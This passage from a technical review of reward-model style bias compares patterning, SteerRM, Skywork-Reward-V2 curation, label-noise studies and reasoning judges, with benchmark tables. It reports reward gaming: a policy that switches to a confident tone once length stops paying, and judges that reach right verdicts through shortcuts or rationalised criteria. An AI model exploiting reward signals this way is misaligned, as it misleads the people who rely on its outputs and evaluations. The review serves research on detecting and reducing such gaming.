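Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target requires another full training run. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether weights computed for Gemma 2 9B would work for other models. With the main target, the changes in points were:

| Reward model trained with the same weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
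|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

The weights carried over well within the Gemma family, so a developer could compute them on a small model and use them on a larger one. They did very little for Llama, where the gain on Hard is less than twice its standard error of 1.6. The pairs that encourage a bias may therefore depend on the model as well as the data. The Llama run also used a learning rate five times that of the Gemma 2 9B run, so the architecture may not fully explain the difference.

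### SteerRM: suppressing style features after training

*SteerRM*, which produced the modest gain on a Gemma-based model described earlier, works on a reward model that has already been trained. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, plus copies with the same words and no markup. The researchers then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how strongly and how consistently they responded to the markup. Most of the top-ranked features were in the model's first few layers, and one responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

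Whenever the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets the ten highest-ranked features to zero and rebuilds the internal state from the rest. The table shows the changes, in points, from SteerRM and some variants.

| Intervention | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features, mean of six Llama-based reward models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | +0.4 |
| Ten features, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
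| Same model, features chosen with pairs from RM-Bench | −6.9 | −0.5 | +13.2 | +2.0 |
| Same model, style direction subtracted without an autoencoder | −68.1 | −20.9 | +34.2 | −18.2 |
| Skywork's features suppressed in the Tulu reward model | −37.7 | −10.4 | +28.4 | −6.5 |

The two interventions that raised Hard accuracy the most also badly damaged the reward model. Subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations raised Hard accuracy to 81.5% but lowered Normal accuracy to 54.0%, close to chance. The model became strongly biased toward plain answers and could hardly judge content. The researchers present the Tulu result as evidence that style features transfer between models. It may be, but Normal accuracy fell by more than 10 points there too.

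With its own ten features, a model improves on Hard by 3.4 to 10.3 points and loses a little on Normal in all six cases. This fits a method that can remove a cue but can't teach the model anything new. Considerable bias remains, with the Skywork model still scoring 83.9% on Easy and 56.5% on Hard. The selected features reflect markup and not length, because the plain copies keep every word of the originals. RM-Bench varies both.

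The method can target other cues, given suitable pairs. In a test on 200 math and code items, adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing features linked to politeness raised it to 66.0%, a gain of about ten items.

On reward models built on Gemma 2 2B, patterning raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points, compared with 5.7 for SteerRM. But patterning also lowered Easy accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 4.3 for SteerRM, and Normal accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1. For a developer who already has a trained reward model, SteerRM also takes far less compute, as long as a sparse autoencoder exists for that model's architecture.

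### One benchmark as target and test

The main objection to patterning is that it uses the same RM-Bench items to set its target and to measure its success. The susceptibilities describe how each training pair affects the loss on those items, and the results are accuracies on them.

Two facts limit how much this can inflate the results. No RM-Bench pair enters the training set, and the main target consists of three numbers, so the weights can't adapt to individual test items as a trained model could. The inflation may still be substantial. When SteerRM chose its features with pairs from RM-Bench instead of its own, its gain on Hard for the Skywork model rose from 9.2 to 13.2 points.

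Wang and colleagues address this by testing on RewardBench 2, whose prompts and answers are independent of both the training data and the target. Accuracy on it fell by only 1.4 points under the main target. But they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and its strength, so they call it a validation set rather than a held-out test.

The fifteen-loss version strengthens the objection, because it fits RM-Bench more closely and has the better RM-Bench average but lost three times as much on RewardBench 2. Computing the weights from half of the RM-Bench items and testing on the other half would have given a clearer answer, though only about the kinds of bias that RM-Bench contains.

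A separate line of work has such a split. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) also give each preference pair its own weight, but they find the weights by calculating how changing each one would affect the trained model's loss on a small target set. They adjust the weights, train again and repeat. Their training data were 155,577 votes from the public site Arena, and their target set was 6,796 pairs on science, math and coding. On another 6,796 pairs not used to choose the weights, the average loss fell from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing gives 0.693, so the unweighted model did only slightly better than guessing in this domain.

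Weights learned on a model with 0.5 billion parameters also improved models with up to 7 billion. This is better evidence that learned weights generalize to new pairs, but Driss and colleagues measured loss in a subject area, not resistance to style. They noticed that some rival methods, which keep only the pairs that look most useful, favored longer answers when they discarded most of the data.

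Even a held-out test set would not show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish the two, even if the true quality of every answer is known, because the policy's answers move away from that set during training.

They demonstrate this with a 3-billion-parameter language model, Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model, and a penalty on every token. The answers became shorter but more confident in tone, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions while staying the same on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Presumably, once longer answers stopped raising the reward, a confident tone was the next most effective way to raise it.

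Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none had the evidence needed to rule out such a substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or policy training, with at least two different starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers.

DynaCF, patterning and SteerRM have not been put through that test. DynaCF is perhaps the least vulnerable, since its rules neutralize confident and formulaic wording as well as length and Markdown. Patterning doesn't require a list of surface features, but its target comes from a benchmark that varies only length and Markdown, so the weights could shift a bias toward confident wording without this showing in the RM-Bench scores.

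## Skywork-Reward-V2: changing the data and labels and keeping the loss

DynaCF and patterning only change how much each existing pair counts, so they can't teach a model anything missing from the training data. Skywork-Reward-V2 replaces the pairs instead. Liu and colleagues argue that open reward models are brittle mainly because their preference data are narrow, machine-labelled or poorly checked. They trained eight reward models on a new dataset, SynPref-40M, with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

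### The evidence against new losses

Skywork-Reward-V2 first compares Skywork's first-generation reward model, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with variants that other teams made by changing the loss. The original averaged 71.2% over seven benchmarks, versus 71.0% for the LDL-Reward variant and 65.0% for the QRM variant.

The average gap to LDL-Reward is tiny, but on RM-Bench LDL-Reward scored 3.3 to 3.5 points higher on each of Easy, Normal and Hard. That looks like slightly better judgment with no reduction in style bias. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their claim covers only this model series. They also compared the losses only on older data, so the comparison doesn't show whether a changed loss would help on good data.

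Skywork-Reward-V2 has stronger evidence about the data. It trained a reward model on each of nearly 40 public preference datasets, and the best one averaged 69.4%. A model trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9%. Even the model trained on OffsetBias, which targets style bias, scored 63.5% on RM-Bench, well below the 70 to 73% from many general datasets.

### How Skywork curated 40 million pairs

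SynPref-40M consists of 40 million public pairs from more than 40 sources, and over 99% of them contain text written by language models. Liu and colleagues kept 26 million. In the first stage, they worked on fewer than a million pairs:

1. Language models describe each pair. They name the type of task, judge how objective and how controversial the preference is, and write a guideline for choosing between the two answers.
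2. People label a small set with the help of these descriptions. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but the final judgment is theirs.
3. A reward model trains on pairs that language models have labelled, and the team tests it on the pairs that people labelled.
4. For each human-labelled pair, a search finds similar pairs in the unlabelled pool. It fetches more of them where the reward model did badly.
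5. Several language models label the new pairs by repeated voting. Their prompt includes similar pairs with human labels as examples.
6. The new pairs join the training set, and the cycle repeats, for eight rounds in all.

The number of pairs fetched in step 4 depends on p, the probability that the reward model assigns to the answer people chose:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 · (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

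| Reward margin | p | 8 · (1 − p) | Pairs fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | not used | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1 |

The count drops from 8 to 4 when the model ranks a pair correctly by a narrow margin, and rounding up keeps it from falling below 1 even when the model is confident and correct. Suppose the model ranks 75 of 100 human-labelled pairs correctly, all with p = 0.9, and gets 25 wrong. The search then fetches 75 pairs for the correct ones and 200 for the errors, so the 25 errors account for almost three quarters of the new data.

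Skywork-Reward-V2 resembles Adv-RM and REFORM in starting from the reward model's own errors. But it adds existing pairs with new labels, so it finds common weaknesses rather than the bizarre answers that a policy might eventually discover.

Fewer than 20 human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 labels in total. Liu and colleagues estimate that each label cost 10 to 70 cents.

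The second stage processes the tens of millions of remaining pairs without human annotators. The main filter keeps a pair if its original label agrees with a reward model trained only on human labels, and also with either the best model from the first stage or the language models. When the best model disagrees with the original label, the language models label the pair, again with human-labeled examples in the prompt.

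Filtering pairs with a reward model could reinforce its biases. In the 60:40 example, a model that always favors the longer answer matches the 60 labels and contradicts the 40. If a developer dropped those 40, the longer answer would win every remaining pair, and training would push the length bonus up without limit. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model that selects its own training pairs by their loss. With 40% of the labels reversed, it performed worst of the variants they compared.

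Liu and colleagues rely on the human-trained model to prevent this. In a check on random samples, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two-model filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. When the older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did the filtering, they agreed with 69% and 57%. The check didn't look at length or formatting, so it isn't direct evidence that the filter is free of style bias.

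### Accuracy on RM-Bench

The first row of the table is the best earlier open reward model in the paper's comparison. The other rows are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, all trained on the same 26 million pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 78.7 |
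| Qwen3-4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |

The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, does about as well on Hard as the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. As the Qwen models get larger, accuracy rises by 15 points on Hard but barely changes on Easy.

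These figures can't separate the effect of the data from that of the base model, but two comparisons help. DynaCF's baseline has the same Qwen3-8B base and loss as the Skywork model but was trained on the much smaller HelpSteer3 dataset. Wang and colleagues trained their Gemma 2 9B baseline on Skywork's older 80,000 pairs, and the Skywork team also trained Gemma 2 9B on the curated pairs.

| Base model and training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
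|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, curated pairs | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, older Skywork pairs | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, curated pairs | not reported | not reported | not reported | 86.1 | 78.1 |

For Qwen3-8B, the curated pairs raised Hard accuracy by 20.3 points and Normal accuracy by 9.1, without lowering Easy accuracy. With the same base model, DynaCF's weights raised Hard accuracy by 4.6 points. By the formulas in the RM-Bench illustration, the mean quality margin rose from 0.65 to 0.96 and the style bonus fell from 0.65 to 0.44. So the new data made the model better at judging quality and less biased toward style, although its accuracy is still 22 points lower on Hard than on Easy.

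Scores from different papers don't match exactly, but the mismatch is probably too small to explain these gains. Three older reward models that both papers list have averages 1.2 to 2.0 points higher in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper. The Skywork team's own model trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 70.4% on RM-Bench, close to DynaCF's 72.2%.

In the Gemma comparison, the average on RM-Bench rose by 19 points, but the RewardBench 2 score rose by less than one. Wang and colleagues may have computed the RewardBench 2 score differently, since their model scores higher than the 75.3% that the Skywork team reports for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the same older pairs. If the scores are comparable, much of the gain on RM-Bench didn't carry over to new prompts.

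Liu and colleagues' results support the view that data matter more than the loss, but the base model also has a large effect. On identical data, Llama-3.1-8B scores 16.4 points higher on Hard than Qwen3-8B, a gap nearly as large as the one between HelpSteer3 and the curated pairs.

### Which parts of the curation helped

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved on the first small model. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early dataset, beat the best earlier open reward model.

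The next table gives the average score over six benchmarks for different ways of treating the same pairs, after all eight rounds of the first stage.

| Treatment of the pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2 |
| Filtered by the reward model and language models, with no human labels | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human labels | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human labels, plus rejected pairs with their labels swapped | 83.0 |

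Human guidance added about 5 points. Swapping the labels of the discarded pairs added another 4 points (last row), which shows that many of those pairs were informative but mislabelled. Without human labels, adding swapped pairs gained only 0.3 points, so the automatic filter alone couldn't reliably tell which labels were wrong.

The human labels needed support too, and most of their value came from careful checking. In a separate first-round test, the starting model averaged 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. Showing annotators the language models' descriptions raised it to 72.1, and letting them use search engines and language models raised it to 74.2. Each group of labels covered different pairs, and the choice of pairs alone could shift the result by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be due to chance.

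Language models also labelled better when the prompt included similar human-labelled pairs. On objective questions, their labels matched the stored human ones 93% of the time with these examples and 75% without them. People without such tools matched them 81% of the time. The 93% is probably somewhat too high, because the examples came from the same collection as the labels being checked.

All of these tests use averages over several benchmarks, so they don't show which part of the curation reduced style bias.

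### Could the training pairs overlap with the benchmarks?

A training set drawn from 40 public sources might contain benchmark questions. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the Skywork team had to remove 4,957 pairs from its first dataset because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

For the new dataset, Liu and colleagues deleted every pair that shared a sequence of 13 words or tokens with the opening prompt of a benchmark item. This filter can't catch overlap with shorter prompts, and some RM-Bench safety prompts are very short. They later searched both prompts and answers for shared sequences as short as five, and had a language model review the matches. It classified none of the new matches as real overlap.

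These checks make copied text unlikely, but they don't rule out paraphrased questions. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, raised this objection to the first version of the paper and added that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question can hide it from such a search. Skywork hadn't released the training pairs, so Wang, who also develops the rival HelpSteer datasets, used an indirect test. In JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions, the 154 knowledge prompts end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't change the correct answer.

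| Reward model | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B, 26 million pairs | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First-generation Llama-3.1-8B, two versions | 58.5–59.7% | 53.0–53.9% | 5.5–5.8 |

The 40-million-pair model is an experimental version that adds the discarded pairs with their labels swapped. It has the highest published RM-Bench scores (93.5% on Hard), but it lost 21 questions in the test, while the others lost 7 to 9. That suggests it had learned something specific to the wording of the benchmark tested. The main 26-million-pair models show no such sign. However, the test covers only one section of one benchmark, and nobody has published an equivalent for RM-Bench.

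RewardBench 2 is the benchmark least exposed to this problem, because it came out just weeks before the reward models did. The Llama model trained on 26 million pairs scored 84.1% on it, up from 71.8% for its first-generation counterpart. A year later, in *Skill-RM*'s comparison, it still scored higher than the other scalar reward models on both RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. However, it came last in Luo and colleagues' competition on rewritten prompts, although the use of rescaled scores may have put it at a disadvantage.

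Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to train two policies by reinforcement learning, and averaged the policies' scores on four chat benchmarks. Zhilin Wang had criticized the first version for omitting this kind of test. The reward models in the table are all from Skywork.

| Reward model used in training | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
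| First generation, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First generation, Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3-4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The V2 Llama reward model produced the best policy in both cases, even for the Qwen policy, which has a different lineage. This is more encouraging than Malik and colleagues' result, in which reward models with a different lineage from the policy barely improved it. But the training prompts came from the Skywork team's own preference data, so the V2 models may have been trained on the same prompts, which would favor them.

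### What wrong labels do to a reward model

If labels matter this much, deliberately reversing some should visibly harm a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the labels in a set of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and trained reward models from two base models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 2B. The accuracy and verdict columns in the table are for DeBERTa.

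| Labels reversed | Drop in pairwise accuracy | Verdicts that differ from the clean model's | Correlation of length and score (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | not given | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% | 0.15 |

Accuracy hardly changed until half the labels were reversed, at which point the data contain no information about quality. The average reward margin shrank much sooner. DeBERTa's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and Gemma's halved at about 33%.

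The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose one answer should win 88% of the time, so the best margin is about 2. If a random 20% of the labels are reversed, that answer wins 0.88 · 0.8 + 0.12 · 0.2 = 73% of the time, and the best margin falls to about 1. The order of the two answers stays the same until the share of reversed labels reaches 50%. Pairwise accuracy depends only on that order, so a developer who tracks accuracy alone would miss most of the damage.

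As the labels got worse, length predicted the scores better. Wu describes this as a rise in the correlation from 0.16 to 0.39, but the first number is a Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the scores, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which depends only on their order. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 and then fell to 0.15 at 50%. By then the scores were clustered near zero, but their order still correlated with length (Spearman 0.39).

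This order matters because best-of-N selection takes the answer with the top score, however small its lead. Wu used the clean model to score the answers that each DeBERTa or Gemma reward model selected. With 50% of the labels reversed, the answer selected from 64 scored no better than a random one, while the damaged model's own top score kept rising with the number of answers.

The small drops in accuracy may not apply to better data. Zhang and colleagues reversed labels in three datasets and tested the resulting 3-billion-parameter models on RewardBench:

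| Training data | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pairs | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback pairs | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| First-generation Skywork pairs | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the Anthropic data has little room to fall because many of the labels are doubtful. Participants in an experiment by Wu agreed with them only 56.1% of the time. Accuracy on the cleaner Skywork pairs fell 14 points when a fifth of the labels were wrong. The formula doesn't predict such a drop, but it assumes unlimited data, and a real model can memorize individual wrong labels.

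Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train two reward models side by side and have each pick the pairs with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. With 40% of the Skywork labels reversed, this raised accuracy from 60.6% to 69.4%. However, it may be a poor way to reduce surface bias. A model that favors length also has a high loss on pairs where the shorter answer rightly wins, so the method could discard the pairs that would correct the bias. Skywork instead retrieves pairs like the ones the model gets wrong and has them labelled again.

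Labels on close pairs seem to matter most. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, 40% of DeBERTa's predictions changed, almost as many as when half of all labels were random. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed 23% of predictions. People also find close pairs the hardest to label. Skywork's annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide on and prioritized objective, uncontroversial ones. This probably kept many bad labels out of the data but also left fewer examples of subtle differences in taste.

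## RightDiff and STEP-GRM: rewarding the verdict alone or the reasoning too

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so its training can correct only that number. A generative reward model also writes an evaluation, but its training usually uses an outcome-only reward, which depends on the verdict alone. Lai and colleagues' comparison of two judges suggested that one judge can be as accurate as another but give unsound reasons, which a policy then exploits. RightDiff and STEP-GRM, both from 2026, therefore reward the reasoning too.

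### RM-R1: a reward for the right verdict

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters, rewarding only the verdict. The prompt tells the judge to sort each request into chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria, and uses it to compare the two answers. For math and code, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. It then names the winner, and the reward is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 otherwise.

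The training algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It samples several judgments of the same pair (seven in this case) and computes an advantage for each:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose five of the seven verdicts are right. The average reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each right judgment has an advantage of 0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. Training makes the right judgments more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A judgment based on checking the facts and one based on counting bullet points both get 0.63 if they name the right winner. If all seven verdicts are right, every advantage is zero and the pair has no effect on training, even if some of the reasoning was bad.

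Some of the models first learned from about 8,700 written judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted these, but about 25% of the drafts were wrong, mostly on the harder chat pairs. The team gave those to OpenAI's o3 along with the right verdict, and o3 wrote a new argument for it. So on many of the hardest chat pairs, the models learned from arguments written to fit a known answer. The other models skipped this step and started from versions of Qwen that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

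Chen and colleagues also found a serious flaw in the older Skywork collection. In every pair from Magpie Ultra, the rejected answer contains a marker that opens a new turn in the conversation, and the chosen answer doesn't. A reward model could rank all these pairs correctly by looking for the marker, so the team removed them. Wang and colleagues' fifteen-loss target later gave Magpie Ultra less weight.

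| Starting model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 7 billion | 79.2 | 71.7 | 59.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 14 billion | 82.6 | 77.5 | 68.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 32 billion | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 79.1 |
| Qwen taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 75.9 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
| Qwen taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 14 billion | 86.2 | 83.6 | 74.4 | 81.5 |
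| Qwen taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 83.9 |

By the formulas in the RM-Bench illustration, RM-R1, the best of these models, has a mean quality margin of 0.99 and a style bonus of 0.26. Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3-8B, a scalar model, has a margin of 0.96 and a bonus of 0.44. RM-R1 judges content about equally well and has less style bias, but it is four times the size.

Scores depended heavily on model size. Averaged over the RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB benchmarks, the two 7-billion-parameter versions scored 73.9% and 69.2%, below the 77.5% of an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model. The 32-billion-parameter versions scored 81.2% and 81.5%, above the 78.8% of the best scalar model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters. The improvement from training also grew with model size.

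To estimate how much of this came from reasoning, they trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same data to output only the verdict. It scored 75.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.1% for RM-R1. The respective scores were 90.9% and 91.4% on RewardBench, and 65.9% and 73.0% on RMB.

One paper's example shows what an outcome-only reward can miss. Someone asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer lists eleven symptoms without explanation, and the other explains seven. A model trained by reinforcement learning without the written judgments chose the bare list for its relevance, range and clear organization, without checking whether the symptoms were right. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer, partly on the grounds that "vision loss" in the bare list is not typical of the disease. The paper presents this as an example of good judgment. But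 sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and impair vision, so one of RM-R1's reasons for the right verdict is wrong.

### One model, with and without reasoning

RM-R1's test compares two separately trained models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, built a cleaner one, in which the same model can answer directly or reason first. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs in two stages:

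1. The model learns to give its verdict, A or B, as the first token. The loss resembles the Bradley-Terry loss, with the probabilities of the two letters in place of scores.
2. The word "tie" after the prompt switches the model to written reasoning. GRPO trains this mode with a reward of 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted judgment.

The second stage barely changed the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model's direct answers on RM-Bench, which was 77.8% before it and 77.7% after. With reasoning, the same model scored 84.6%. The table lists accuracy for direct answers first, then for reasoning.

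| RM-Bench | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.8 → 76.6 | 82.7 → 83.9 |
| Math | 73.1 → 87.2 | 75.7 → 89.4 |
| Code | 61.8 → 65.9 | 64.9 → 75.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 → 93.4 | 93.1 → 94.5 |
| Easy | 77.4 → 85.2 | 79.4 → 89.5 |
| Normal | 77.1 → 84.0 | 80.1 → 87.8 |
| Hard | 78.8 → 84.5 | 81.5 → 87.4 |
| Average | 77.7 → 84.6 | 80.3 → 88.2 |

Most of the smaller model's gain comes from math, where reasoning lets it work out the answer. It gains less than one point in chat. The average counts every item equally, and math makes up 40% of the items. If the four domains count equally, as in the RM-Bench paper, the smaller model's gain shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.1.

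Reasoning didn't reduce style bias because the direct answers had hardly any. They were already about as accurate on Hard pairs as on Easy ones. By the illustration's formulas, reasoning raised the smaller model's mean quality margin from 0.78 to 1.03, while its style bonus stayed close to zero. It is unclear why the direct answers had so little style bias. Seeing both responses at once, which a scalar model doesn't, may help, but RM-R1 also sees both and its largest versions still have a gap of 13 to 16 points between Easy and Hard.

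Reasoning also turns some right verdicts into wrong ones. On RM-Bench, it changed the larger model's direct answer from wrong to right in 12.0% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.2%. On JudgeBench, the figures were 25.7% and 18.1%. The smaller model's score on JudgeBench's knowledge questions fell from 63.6% to 58.0%, which makes sense because longer reasoning doesn't supply missing facts.

JudgeLRM, another judge trained to reason, has an extreme form of the same imbalance. Its Qwen3-8B version scores 86.4% on RM-Bench math and 93.7% on RewardBench's reasoning section, but only 60.5% on Chat Hard and 54.2% on RM-Bench chat, which is close to guessing. The two chat scores matter most for training a conversational policy.

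### RightDiff: rewarding the right differences

RightDiff, from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, aims at such conversational pairs. (Qiyuan Chen, its lead author, also led the work on STEP-GRM. RM-R1 comes from a different Chen.) The method starts from the observation that two answers usually differ in many ways, only a few of which should decide between them. The judge works in four steps:

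1. **Differences.** It lists up to six differences, quotes both answers as evidence for each, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. Length, wording and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for a particular length or format.
2. **Criteria.** It turns the material differences into two to five rules that don't mention either answer, plus up to two more subjective principles.
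3. **Evaluation.** It compares the answers on each criterion separately and records A, B or a tie.
4. **Judgment.** It weighs these results by importance, instead of counting them, and names the winner.

A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the training examples for this format, completing each step in a separate call without access to the label. In step 2 it received only the prompt and the list of differences, so it couldn't shape the criteria around whichever answer looked better. The team discarded every example whose verdict disagreed with the label or whose quotations didn't match the answers word for word, then trained on 50,000 of the rest.

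Reinforcement learning then used 5,000 pairs that the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts, so none of them was trivially easy or hopeless. The reward is

R = R_out · R_align

R_out is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. R_align measures how well the judge's differences and criteria match the teacher's, which serve as reference evidence:

R_align = (sum of the match scores) / K

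A second language model, Qwen3.6-35B, pairs each of the judge's claims with at most one reference item and scores the match from 0 to 1. It considers at most K claims, where K is the number of reference items.

Suppose there are four reference items and the judge makes six claims. Only the first four claims count, and they match with scores of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so R_align is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. The reward is 0.6 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, whereas an outcome-only reward would be 1 or 0. A judgment that reached the right verdict by counting bullet points might score 0.1, so the two correct judgments get different rewards in GRPO training. Listing more than four differences doesn't raise the reward, and one vague remark can't match several reference items.

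Chen and colleagues tested each part of this reward on Qwen3-8B. The fourth column gives the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match the reference evidence.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, unsupported reasons | Differences listed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Then outcome-only reward | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% | 2.5 |
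| Then R_out and R_align added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Then full reward, no limit on claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Then full reward, no one-to-one matching | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Then full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% | 3.3 |

The outcome-only reward raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it by 1.7 points on RM-Bench. It also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsupported reasons from 11.5% to 21.6%. These results are consistent with the judge learning more shortcuts, which lower accuracy on RM-Bench but often don't on RewardBench. The drop on RM-Bench is small and could be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs, but the increase in unsupported reasons is much harder to attribute to chance.

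The improvement to 5.1% should be interpreted more cautiously because the full reward favors agreement with Qwen's list of reasons, and the test measures the same kind of agreement. The paper calls the reference evidence "human-verified", but people verified at most the label, and Qwen wrote the reasons. A judge would get no reward for finding a valid difference that Qwen missed.

The separate test on HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their choices in writing, is therefore more informative. Qwen3.7-Max converted pairs on which the annotators agreed into reference evidence. The share of this evidence that the judge found fell from 68.3% to 54.1% with the outcome-only reward and rose to 79.6% with the full reward. Verdict accuracy was 75.1% with the outcome-only reward and 77.7% with the full reward.

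### STEP-GRM: a separate judge for each criterion

RightDiff compares the judge's reasons with a reference list. STEP-GRM, introduced in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), instead checks whether each claim is correct. Its judge writes several criteria, notes which answer, if either, each one favors, and then gives a verdict. If training rewards only the verdict, the judge can choose a winner first and then mark every criterion as favoring that answer.

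To prevent this, the team trained a small second model, which they call a probe. They took the teacher's judgments apart into 10,000 examples with one criterion each, and trained Qwen3-4B to say whether the first answer is better on that criterion, the second is, or they tie. The probe never sees the other criteria or the judge's verdict, and it stays fixed while the judge trains. The reward is

R = R_out + R_crit + 0.2 · R_fmt

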